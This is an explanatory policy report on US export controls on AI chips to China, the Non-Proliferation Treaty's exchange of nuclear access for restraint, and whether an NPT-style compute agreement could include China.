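# Chip export controls on China and the prospects for an AI safety regime that includes China

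## What are chip denial and an inclusive compute regime?

Export controls are laws that forbid companies from sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It has also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of some of these machines. The stated reasons are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, warned that AI models trained on these chips could help China design better weapons and make battlefield decisions faster.

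Other proposals treat advanced AI as a danger that no country can contain alone. Under these proposals, the countries with the most compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) would accept common limits and let others check that they comply. Many of the proposals need China to join. It is far from obvious that a government can shut a rival out of the chip market and later sign such an agreement with it.

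### AI chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips or the Ascend line from the Chinese company Huawei. It performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which suits AI because training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Only a few companies can make these chips, which contain billions of transistors, according to ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

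No single chip can train a leading model in a practical amount of time. In January 2025 US officials set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for the most capable models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A chip that just reaches the main US export control threshold performs at most 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It would take more than 10,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Twenty thousand such chips would take a little over six months, and longer in practice, because chips sit idle some of the time while data moves between them. So a government that wants to limit large training runs can start by counting chips.

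The supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few places. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the chips, and American firms also sell much of the design software. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the fabrication. Its factories depend on machines from a few toolmakers. GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge* lists the main ones as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung lead in making this memory. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts regard it as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips too.

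Much of this work happens outside the United States. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, Washington claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that many of the controlled chips come from foreign factories that use them.

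The controls reach far but have gaps. Huawei got TSMC to make Ascend chips by ordering through other design firms. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in a single year, partly because Dutch and Japanese rules let toolmakers there sell machines that American firms could not. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP report that found this, blames large differences in how well the countries involved can apply controls. Because suppliers are spread across countries, Washington would also need several other governments to agree if it ever offered China tools or memory in return for limits on AI.

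### Total processing performance

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The total covers all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C). Manufacturers count it as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

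The last factor is needed because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, often about twice as fast at half the length, so a count of operations alone would overstate the performance of a chip running at 8 bits. Under the formula, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800, the main threshold. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

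Buyers can get around a threshold on single chips by ordering more of the weaker ones. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. The strictest tier covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 and 200 square millimetres of advanced silicon has a density of 8, so it falls in the strictest tier, although it would take three of them to match one chip with a TPP of 4,800.

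TPP can also be added up across chips, which makes it a possible unit for an international agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used it to set quotas for whole countries. The November 2026 rule on rented compute applies above 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 2,500 chips at the threshold. However, TPP measures only arithmetic, not memory, and fast memory matters a good deal for running a model after training.

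### The controls since 2022

The main steps are these.

- October 2022: the United States required licences for sending China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, along with certain chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: after Nvidia had brought out the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips, the Bureau adopted the TPP thresholds, caught both chips and told its licensing staff to start from a "presumption of denial" for China.
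- December 2024: new rules covered high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and the Bureau blacklisted 140 more companies and other bodies.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips across most of the world, which the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce.
- Spring and summer 2025: the Trump administration first stopped free sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to fit under the 2023 thresholds while keeping its fast memory, and then approved them in return for 15% of the proceeds.
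- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, as ABC News recounts.
- November 2026: the Bureau extended licensing to chips for data centres, wherever they stand, that rent large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an uneven but clear long-term trend towards tighter control. This is a good description of the controls on chipmaking tools, memory and rented compute. The record on finished chips is more mixed, because the government has twice reopened sales it had blocked. The most advanced chips remain banned, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

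### Denial, conditional access and an inclusive regime

Denial is a policy of keeping AI chips, chipmaking tools or rented compute from a named country. Unlike ordinary licensing, it sets no terms on which the country could regain access. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, one goal of the 2022 controls was to impair Chinese AI by cutting off access to high-end chips. The official phrase "presumption of denial" describes a slightly weaker policy, since officials may still approve individual cases. But it gives Chinese buyers no conditions to meet, and its effect on the country as a whole is much the same.

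Conditional access is the right to buy or rent compute as long as the customer meets stated conditions on its use and compliance is checked. An inclusive compute regime is an agreement in which rivals, including China, accept common limits on AI computing and checks on their compliance.

Suppose a company in the Chinese province of Guizhou plans a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips, enough for the six-month training run described above. Under denial, the American supplier cannot ship the chips, whatever the company promises. The company may give up, smuggle the chips in, or use Huawei chips instead. Outsiders have no right to inspect the site in any of these cases.

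Under conditional access, the company can receive the chips, or rent them in Malaysia, if it accepts certain terms. It might have to refuse military customers, give notice before a very large training run and admit an auditor. If it breaks the terms, deliveries stop or the rental ends. The supplier's government sets the terms and takes on no duties itself. The terms don't cover a neighboring data center that runs on Huawei chips.

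Under an inclusive regime, the company would have to declare both buildings, and the limit on training runs would apply to each of them. The limit would also apply to a data centre in Texas, which inspectors from China or an international body would have some way to check. This would require much more of both governments. A country could join an inclusive regime with or without first having conditional access.

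American policy has combined the first two. The Diffusion Rule would have given access to the best chips to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. China would have stayed under the presumption of denial. Since January 2026, officials have reviewed Chinese applications for H200-class chips case by case, according to Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). That is a step towards conditional access. The 15% and 25% payments are different because they add no limits on how a buyer may use the chips.

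### Why a safety regime might need China

China has leading AI developers. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, used Nvidia's H800 chip for its language model. If the worry is that someone will build a system that escapes control or helps terrorists make a weapon, an agreement that excludes such companies would address only part of the danger.

Limits that bind only one side would also be hard to keep. If the United States capped the size of training runs at home while Chinese developers continued without a cap, American companies would lose some of their lead each month. A government that bans chip sales to protect that lead would then have to defend a law that reduces it. Chinese leaders would face the same pressure if they imposed limits first.

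However, a country far enough ahead could slow down for a while without its rival's consent, and chip denial might lengthen that lead. Alternatively, the countries that control the supply chain could impose limits on everyone else by withholding chips. Both ideas depend on China staying well behind in chipmaking, and neither would constrain it once it caught up.

An agreement might limit the number of operations in a training run or the TPP gathered in one place. It might also require owners to register large data centres, forbid particular uses such as weapons design, or oblige developers to pause when tests reveal a dangerous ability. The United States and China have no such agreement in force, but in September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the channel, called the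 "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

### Three answers to the central question

The rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November 2026. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day and spoke warmly of their relationship, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Washington is thus pursuing denial and dialogue at the same time. Does denial make it harder or easier to bring China into a regime later, or does it make little difference?

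Some argue that denying China chips now blocks its inclusion in a safety regime later. They expect a country that cannot buy chips to build its own, after which it no longer needs what the other side could offer. Foreigners cannot observe its factories and data centres, and its leaders come to see "safety" as another word for containment. Some of the companies and analysts whose views the Congressional Research Service collected make the economic part of this argument, that controls push China to replace foreign technology.

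Others argue that denial makes inclusion possible, because a shortage of compute gives China a reason to accept inspection and gives the United States something to offer in return. This works only if the shortage lasts until serious talks begin and Washington is then willing to sell. Export controls that set no terms for resuming sales do not commit Washington to selling.

Denial may also matter little either way. China adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and might have pursued it just as hard even if Nvidia's products had been freely on sale. Its decision on a safety regime might then depend on how much its leaders fear the technology and whether they trust the inspectors. In its rule of December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades,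 and also that China was responding to the restrictions with new factories and money for domestic toolmakers. Both can be true, so the choice between these answers depends on how much of the effort would have happened without the controls.

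## Did access to nuclear technology buy restraint under the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Proposals to offer China chips in return for limits on AI have a well-known precedent. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. In the usual account, the nuclear powers offered them civilian nuclear technology in return and promised to work towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and few members have tried to build a bomb, but it is much less certain that the technology is the reason.

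### The terms of the treaty

The treaty has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a weapon before 1967, although France and China joined only in 1992. Every other country joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty's main promises are in five articles.

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", in the words of the IAEA's *Text of the NPT* (1985), or help other states to make them.
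- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states will not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to such states only if safeguards cover the material.
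- Article IV: all members may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and they will help one another to do so.
- Article VI: all members will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Article IV gives members only a weak claim to other countries' nuclear technology. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right", which is an odd thing to offer in exchange for restraint because countries already have it. Members must help one another, but no supplier has to provide a reactor to any particular country. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that a group of states had for decades hampered this right or attached irrelevant conditions to it.

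Verdier (2008) points out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the treaty allowed nuclear sales to non-members if the particular plant was under safeguards. Members had to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, so non-members got better terms on this point.

### Access first, then denial

The offer of nuclear technology predates the treaty. The United States kept its nuclear knowledge secret after the Second World War, until President Eisenhower changed course with his "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. The IAEA followed in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) describes its two jobs as running safeguards and promoting civilian uses through technical cooperation.

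The United States and the Soviet Union had motives besides restraint for sharing nuclear technology. Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller trace the end of nuclear secrecy to the rivalry between the superpowers, in which each shared technology with allies such as France or China. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), the Watson Institute's summary of their article, says that the superpowers soon afterwards worked together to set up the IAEA and put safeguards on the help they gave.

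American officials also saw that exports could give them influence. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which run on uranium enriched in the isotope that splits easily. Few countries could enrich uranium, so the owner of such a reactor usually had to import its fuel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) recounts that the United States kept the fuel cheap to encourage countries to choose this design. The Soviet Union similarly used fuel supplies to control its clients' programmes.

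Enrichment and reprocessing would free a country from this dependence and also bring it close to a bomb. An enrichment plant can make both reactor fuel and the highly enriched uranium needed for a weapon. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This did not break the treaty, because India had never signed it. The next year the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for their sales. According to Verdier, the first members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada, and 38 more countries had joined by 2008.

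During the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted planned exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. A 1978 law made American nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, and the advantage of staying outside the treaty largely disappeared.

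Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, considers this cooperation among suppliers crucial. A government that wants a bomb can choose among sellers when exporters compete for customers, but fewer governments can get what they need when exporters form a cartel or powerful states block the deals.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. This is evidence against the idea that access encouraged restraint. Fuhrmann assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and combined statistical tests with case studies. The finding held even for training scientists and supplying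 research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined aid from the IAEA itself, which is about as close as aid gets to Article IV in practice, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They too found that aid was associated with proliferation, in their case technical help with the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel.

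An association between civil nuclear aid and weapons programmes is hard to interpret. A government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors and training, so the ambition may come before the aid. The aid may also help a weapons programme less than one would expect. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civil nuclear cooperation often hampered developing countries in building weapons capacity.

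*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies from four scholars to Fuhrmann's article, but Miller's 2017 article contains a more direct test. Miller set aside research reactors and agreements on paper, and asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to start seeking weapons. The data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year.

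| Country's situation | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| No working power reactor | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one working power reactor | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor, either working or being built | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one power reactor, either working or being built | 0.51% | 780 |

The answer depends on when a country is counted as having nuclear power. Countries with working power reactors were slightly less likely than others to start a nuclear weapons programme. If countries still building their first reactor are included, the group was more than twice as likely as the rest to start one, although a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. These comparisons rest on only 15 new weapons programmes in 47 years. One began in a country with a working power reactor, and three more in countries that were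 still building their first.

Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for differences such as wealth, industrial capacity, alliances and rivalries. In seven, nuclear power was negatively associated with starting a weapons programme, but in none of the nine was the association statistically distinguishable from zero. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, having a power programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, while having a basic industrial capacity multiplied them by more than 7. These results count against a large effect, but with so few cases they cannot rule out a modest one in either direction.

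The two findings are compatible. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Such a country might gain knowledge and trained staff without coming to rely on foreign fuel for its electricity. A country with working reactors could lose electricity if foreign suppliers cut off its fuel.

### How access became leverage

Miller argues that power programmes restrained governments in two ways, by attracting attention and by making punishment more expensive.

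Miller measured attention using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated a country's progress in 51.5% of the assessments where it had no nuclear power programme, but in only 14.8% where it had one. They weren't necessarily more accurate about countries with power programmes, because they overestimated those countries' progress much more often. Still, overestimates bring pressure too. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a power programme and in 8.9% if they did not.

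Iraq is an example of the alternative. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without foreign governments noticing. In 1983 the CIA could not identify an Iraqi weapons programme, and thought Iraq would need a large reactor from abroad to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its programme.

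The evidence on punishment comes mainly from Taiwan and South Korea, both of which began weapons programmes and then started building power reactors in the 1970s. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy and expected nuclear power to supply half its electricity soon. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said they had to accept them, because the United States controlled the fuel. When South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and Canada made a similar threat. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

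But both countries also depended on the United States for their defence, and Washington had threatened to withdraw that protection and cut off aid. No one can tell from two cases how much the fuel added. Miller accepts that these are easy cases for the argument because both were American allies.

The broader record supports the same conclusion. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller. Many scholars had doubted that sanctions contributed to this decline, because countries under sanctions usually continued their programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that these scholars were studying the wrong countries.

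Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight of them rely heavily on American trade and aid. Those eight never start if they believe Washington will impose sanctions. The other two go ahead because they have little to lose, and sanctions fail to stop them. Anyone who examined only the sanctions Washington imposed would count two failures and miss the eight successes.

Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s by passing laws that required them. From then on, according to Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), countries that depended on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way. Taiwan is a partial exception, which Miller attributes to its having underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began.

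The reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* found the book version of Miller's argument about sanctions convincing. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group and wider membership of the treaty date from roughly the same period, and many of the dependent countries were also under American military protection, so it is hard to credit sanctions with the whole decline.

### What different countries needed

Verdier's article helps with this problem because it does not look for one cause that fits every country. It models two rivals deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, where z is the intensity of their rivalry and c is the cost of the weapons. A country that arms alone gains z − c, and its rival loses z. If both arm, each loses c, and if neither does, each gets zero. When z is larger than c, each country does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed.

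The nuclear powers can change this by offering a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threatening a penalty, d, for staying out. If its rival stays disarmed, a country will prefer to join and comply when

a ≥ z − c − d, or equivalently a + d ≥ z − c.

The condition for restraint is the same if the rival acquires nuclear weapons. Rewards and threats can therefore substitute for each other, and a more intense rivalry requires more of the two combined.

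If z − c is 1, 3 and 9 for three countries in different rivalries, a single treaty that relied on rewards would have to offer each of them 9 to bring them all in, for a total of 27. It would take much less to offer a treaty worth 1, add a private deal worth 2 for the second country, and leave the third outside under threat of penalties.

In Verdier's account, the superpowers faced roughly three groups of countries, which differed in what it took to get them to join. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and others joined quickly, and would probably have settled for less than the treaty offered. A second group needed something extra, usually military protection. Norway ruled out a bomb once it had joined NATO, and most of Eastern Europe relied on the Soviet Union's weapons. American mediation and money helped to persuade Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to join after the Soviet Union collapsed. For a third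 group, no offer the superpowers were willing to make was large enough. India, Pakistan and Israel have never signed, while Argentina, Brazil and South Africa held out for decades. Verdier also reports a statistical relation between how burdensome compliance was for a country, what incentives it received and whether it joined.

Sweden shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of access. It had no ally to protect it and had designed its nuclear power programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons. Miller emphasises that Sweden came to depend on American heavy water and later on American fuel, which it could not use for weapons without wrecking its plans for nuclear power. Verdier cites Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden's decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired the bomb. If Erlander meant it, the most valuable thing Sweden got from the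 treaty was West Germany's signature. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* makes a similar point about Canada and Australia, which could build nuclear weapons but trust the treaty to prevent the weapons' uncontrolled spread.

### Collusion between the superpowers

For simplicity, Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player. But the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, and a country punished by one might have turned to the other. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, try to explain why this seldom worked.

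Coe and Vaynman begin with two older views of the treaty. One is the "grand bargain", in which countries give up weapons because the terms suit them. The other is a cartel, in which the powerful force the weak to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that the bargain and the coercion depend on each other. Some governments would refuse any bargain the superpowers were able to offer, so the superpowers had to coerce them, and they could do so only by working together. But coercion is demanding, and they could sustain it only because most countries complied willingly.

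The superpowers had learned that their allies' nuclear weapons caused trouble within their alliances. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but the two had fallen out by the time China tested a bomb in 1964. Coe and Vaynman support the theory by documenting how the superpowers cooperated to negotiate and enforce the treaty. They also compiled data on how each superpower reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and found that the data fitted their predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

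This account is more convincing than the idea that countries simply traded restraint for access. It explains why cutting off fuel was a serious threat, since a customer that Washington refused could not count on Moscow to supply it instead. Access still mattered in this account, because attractive terms meant the superpowers had to coerce fewer countries. But the cooperation had limits. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important, and both countries now have nuclear weapons.

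### India's exemption

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its military sites closed. It did not join the treaty or give up its weapons. India had received all the benefits of membership "without any of the drawbacks", according to a critical article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

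American diplomats hoped that the nuclear deal with India would bring more of the country's facilities under safeguards and draw India closer to the treaty. The same article argues that the real goals were trade, defence cooperation and closer relations with India, and that the deal has mostly achieved them. The Heritage Foundation described fears that the deal would weaken the treaty by making the United States appear to disregard it.

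The exemption is strong evidence against the idea that access was a reward for giving up weapons. Decades without most foreign nuclear supplies had not made India disarm. It regained access when the most powerful supplier wanted it as a partner. In return, India accepted inspections of its civilian reactors, so access secured a concession, but a much smaller one than the treaty requires of its members.

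### Which parts did the work

Access alone probably persuaded few governments that seriously wanted a bomb. Countries such as Senegal had little reason to build one, and generous access did not stop India. A specific offer can still secure a specific promise. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes how the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to make nuclear fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation, and how Taiwan later accepted the same condition, though neither had to give up an existing arsenal.

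Security guarantees and superpower pressure mattered more for the countries most likely to build weapons. The threat of denial also had a real effect, but mainly on governments that had come to rely on foreign supplies, such as American fuel, through earlier access.

The threat also worked only if a government expected better treatment for complying. South Africa faced nuclear sanctions from the mid-1970s, but its leaders believed the sanctions would remain because of apartheid even if they ended the weapons programme, so they had little reason to stop. Miller (2019) recommends that the United States grant prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once it reaches a deal, and put nuclear restraint ahead of its other disputes with the country.

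Some of these conditions have weakened. American firms no longer dominate the nuclear market, and *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime was built on.

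## Would the nuclear bargain work for AI chips?

Two proposals would apply the nuclear bargain to AI. Only countries that made their developers follow common safety rules could buy the best chips. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, made the other proposal in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Both plans suit countries that want advanced chips but cannot make them. It is less clear what the plans offer China, which already builds advanced AI and makes some of its own chips.

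### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes building on the existing export controls. The countries that dominate the supply chain would agree not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet international safety standards. They would not restrict other chips. Belfield estimates that fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips would be restricted.

To qualify, a country would have to track its advanced chips and regulate the companies that train the largest models. Those companies might have to give notice before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, assess its risks, protect the finished model from theft and let independent testers examine it before release. If a country fell short, the members could reconsider it once it complied.

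An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write the standards and monitor compliance. It would start by comparing companies' conduct with their published commitments, then monitor data centres remotely, and perhaps eventually inspect them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote its technology, AI, and help more countries benefit from it.

Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. Suppliers would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which might require reports from only six companies. They would then audit the registry and add security features to the chips, and only after that withhold chips from countries outside the agency.

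Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Even so, Belfield argues that the agreement would treat China better than the present controls do, because it would offer China a way to regain access to chips by giving verifiable assurances.

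These two positions are hard to combine. China would have to satisfy an agency that its rival's allies ran and in which it had no seat. Belfield also expects the agreement to continue to keep China from competing at the cutting edge. He separately proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the largest models, and this project might eventually get exclusive first access to the newest chips. If suppliers adopted both ideas, China might be able to buy only the previous generation of chips even if it complied.

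### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's plan has three commitments.

- Safety regulation: members would test the most capable AI systems developed or used on their territory for dangerous abilities, and restrict those that could cause a catastrophe.
- Benefit-sharing: the countries that gain most from AI would help the others, especially poorer members, with cheap access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash.
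- Non-proliferation: members would act together to stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems.

The third commitment relies heavily on export controls. O'Keefe would extend them from chips and chipmaking tools to large amounts of rented compute and to the weights of dangerous models, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy. Outsiders could get such systems only on terms the members had set together. A central body would write the standards, and its experts and other members would check how well each country applied them. A member that broke the rules might be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

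O'Keefe says that most countries willing to accept the terms should be able to join, but leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. O'Keefe warns that if China built an independent chip industry, the plan would be much weaker unless China was a member. The threat to withhold chips would therefore be weakest against China when its membership mattered most. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary on the plan, would avoid this by inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they were not like-minded. It warns that leaving them out could produce rival blocs.

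### How chips compare with uranium

Chips compare well with nuclear goods on scarcity and the number of suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that this concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies can learn to make what they cannot buy. This is a fair warning, but the contrast with uranium is less sharp than the article suggests, because countries can also learn to enrich uranium, as Iraq did in the 1980s.

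Large data centres are also easy to find. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The chips are harder to trace. They give off no radiation for sensors to detect, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China. A government might therefore know where a data centre is without knowing which chips are in it.

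Permitted uses are much harder to tell from forbidden ones with AI chips than with uranium. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5% of the isotope that splits easily, while weapons usually need about 90%. Computations leave no such physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. A chip that has helped design a weapon looks the same as one that has translated novels. Inspectors may not be able to tell from the finished model either. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

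Inspections would also be hard to time. Nuclear inspectors can work from a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Nobody can calculate an equivalent for AI, because the relation between computing power and dangerous abilities is poorly understood. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose chips that would check their own workloads and block forbidden ones, but this depends on whether engineers can build such chips at scale.

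Chips also go out of date quickly. Belfield counts this in the agreement's favour, because a country cannot stockpile chips and must keep buying new ones to stay competitive. This differs from the dependence on reactor fuel that gave the United States leverage over Taiwan and South Korea. A reactor stops when it runs out of fuel, while a data centre that gets no new chips keeps running and its owner falls behind. If the chips still work five years later, the owner can repeat its largest training run, and better training methods may by then produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Cutting off supplies would therefore hold back a competitor but would not reduce the danger from the chips it already has.

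The civilian value of AI chips both helps and hurts the bargain. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in almost every industry. Access to chips is therefore a bigger reward than access to reactors. But a country that cannot buy chips also has a stronger reason to make its own, and a ban blocks much harmless work as well as dangerous work.

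Finally, a tonne of reactor fuel can be used only once, but a trained model can be copied and run wherever there are enough chips. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer has released a model openly, users can remove its safeguards cheaply and nobody can recall it. Chip controls can still limit who trains the most capable models, but they do less to stop a country from using a model that someone else has trained. This also affects benefit-sharing. O'Keefe worries that a member might accept chips and models from the others, then leave the agreement and keep them.

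### Is China a nuclear or a non-nuclear state?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian technology to countries without nuclear weapons. These are also the countries that the IAEA's inspections are meant to check, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains, and the recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept the same safeguards.

China's position in AI is much closer to that of a nuclear power than to that of a state without nuclear weapons. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI research cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calling the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Chatham House's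 *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI further.

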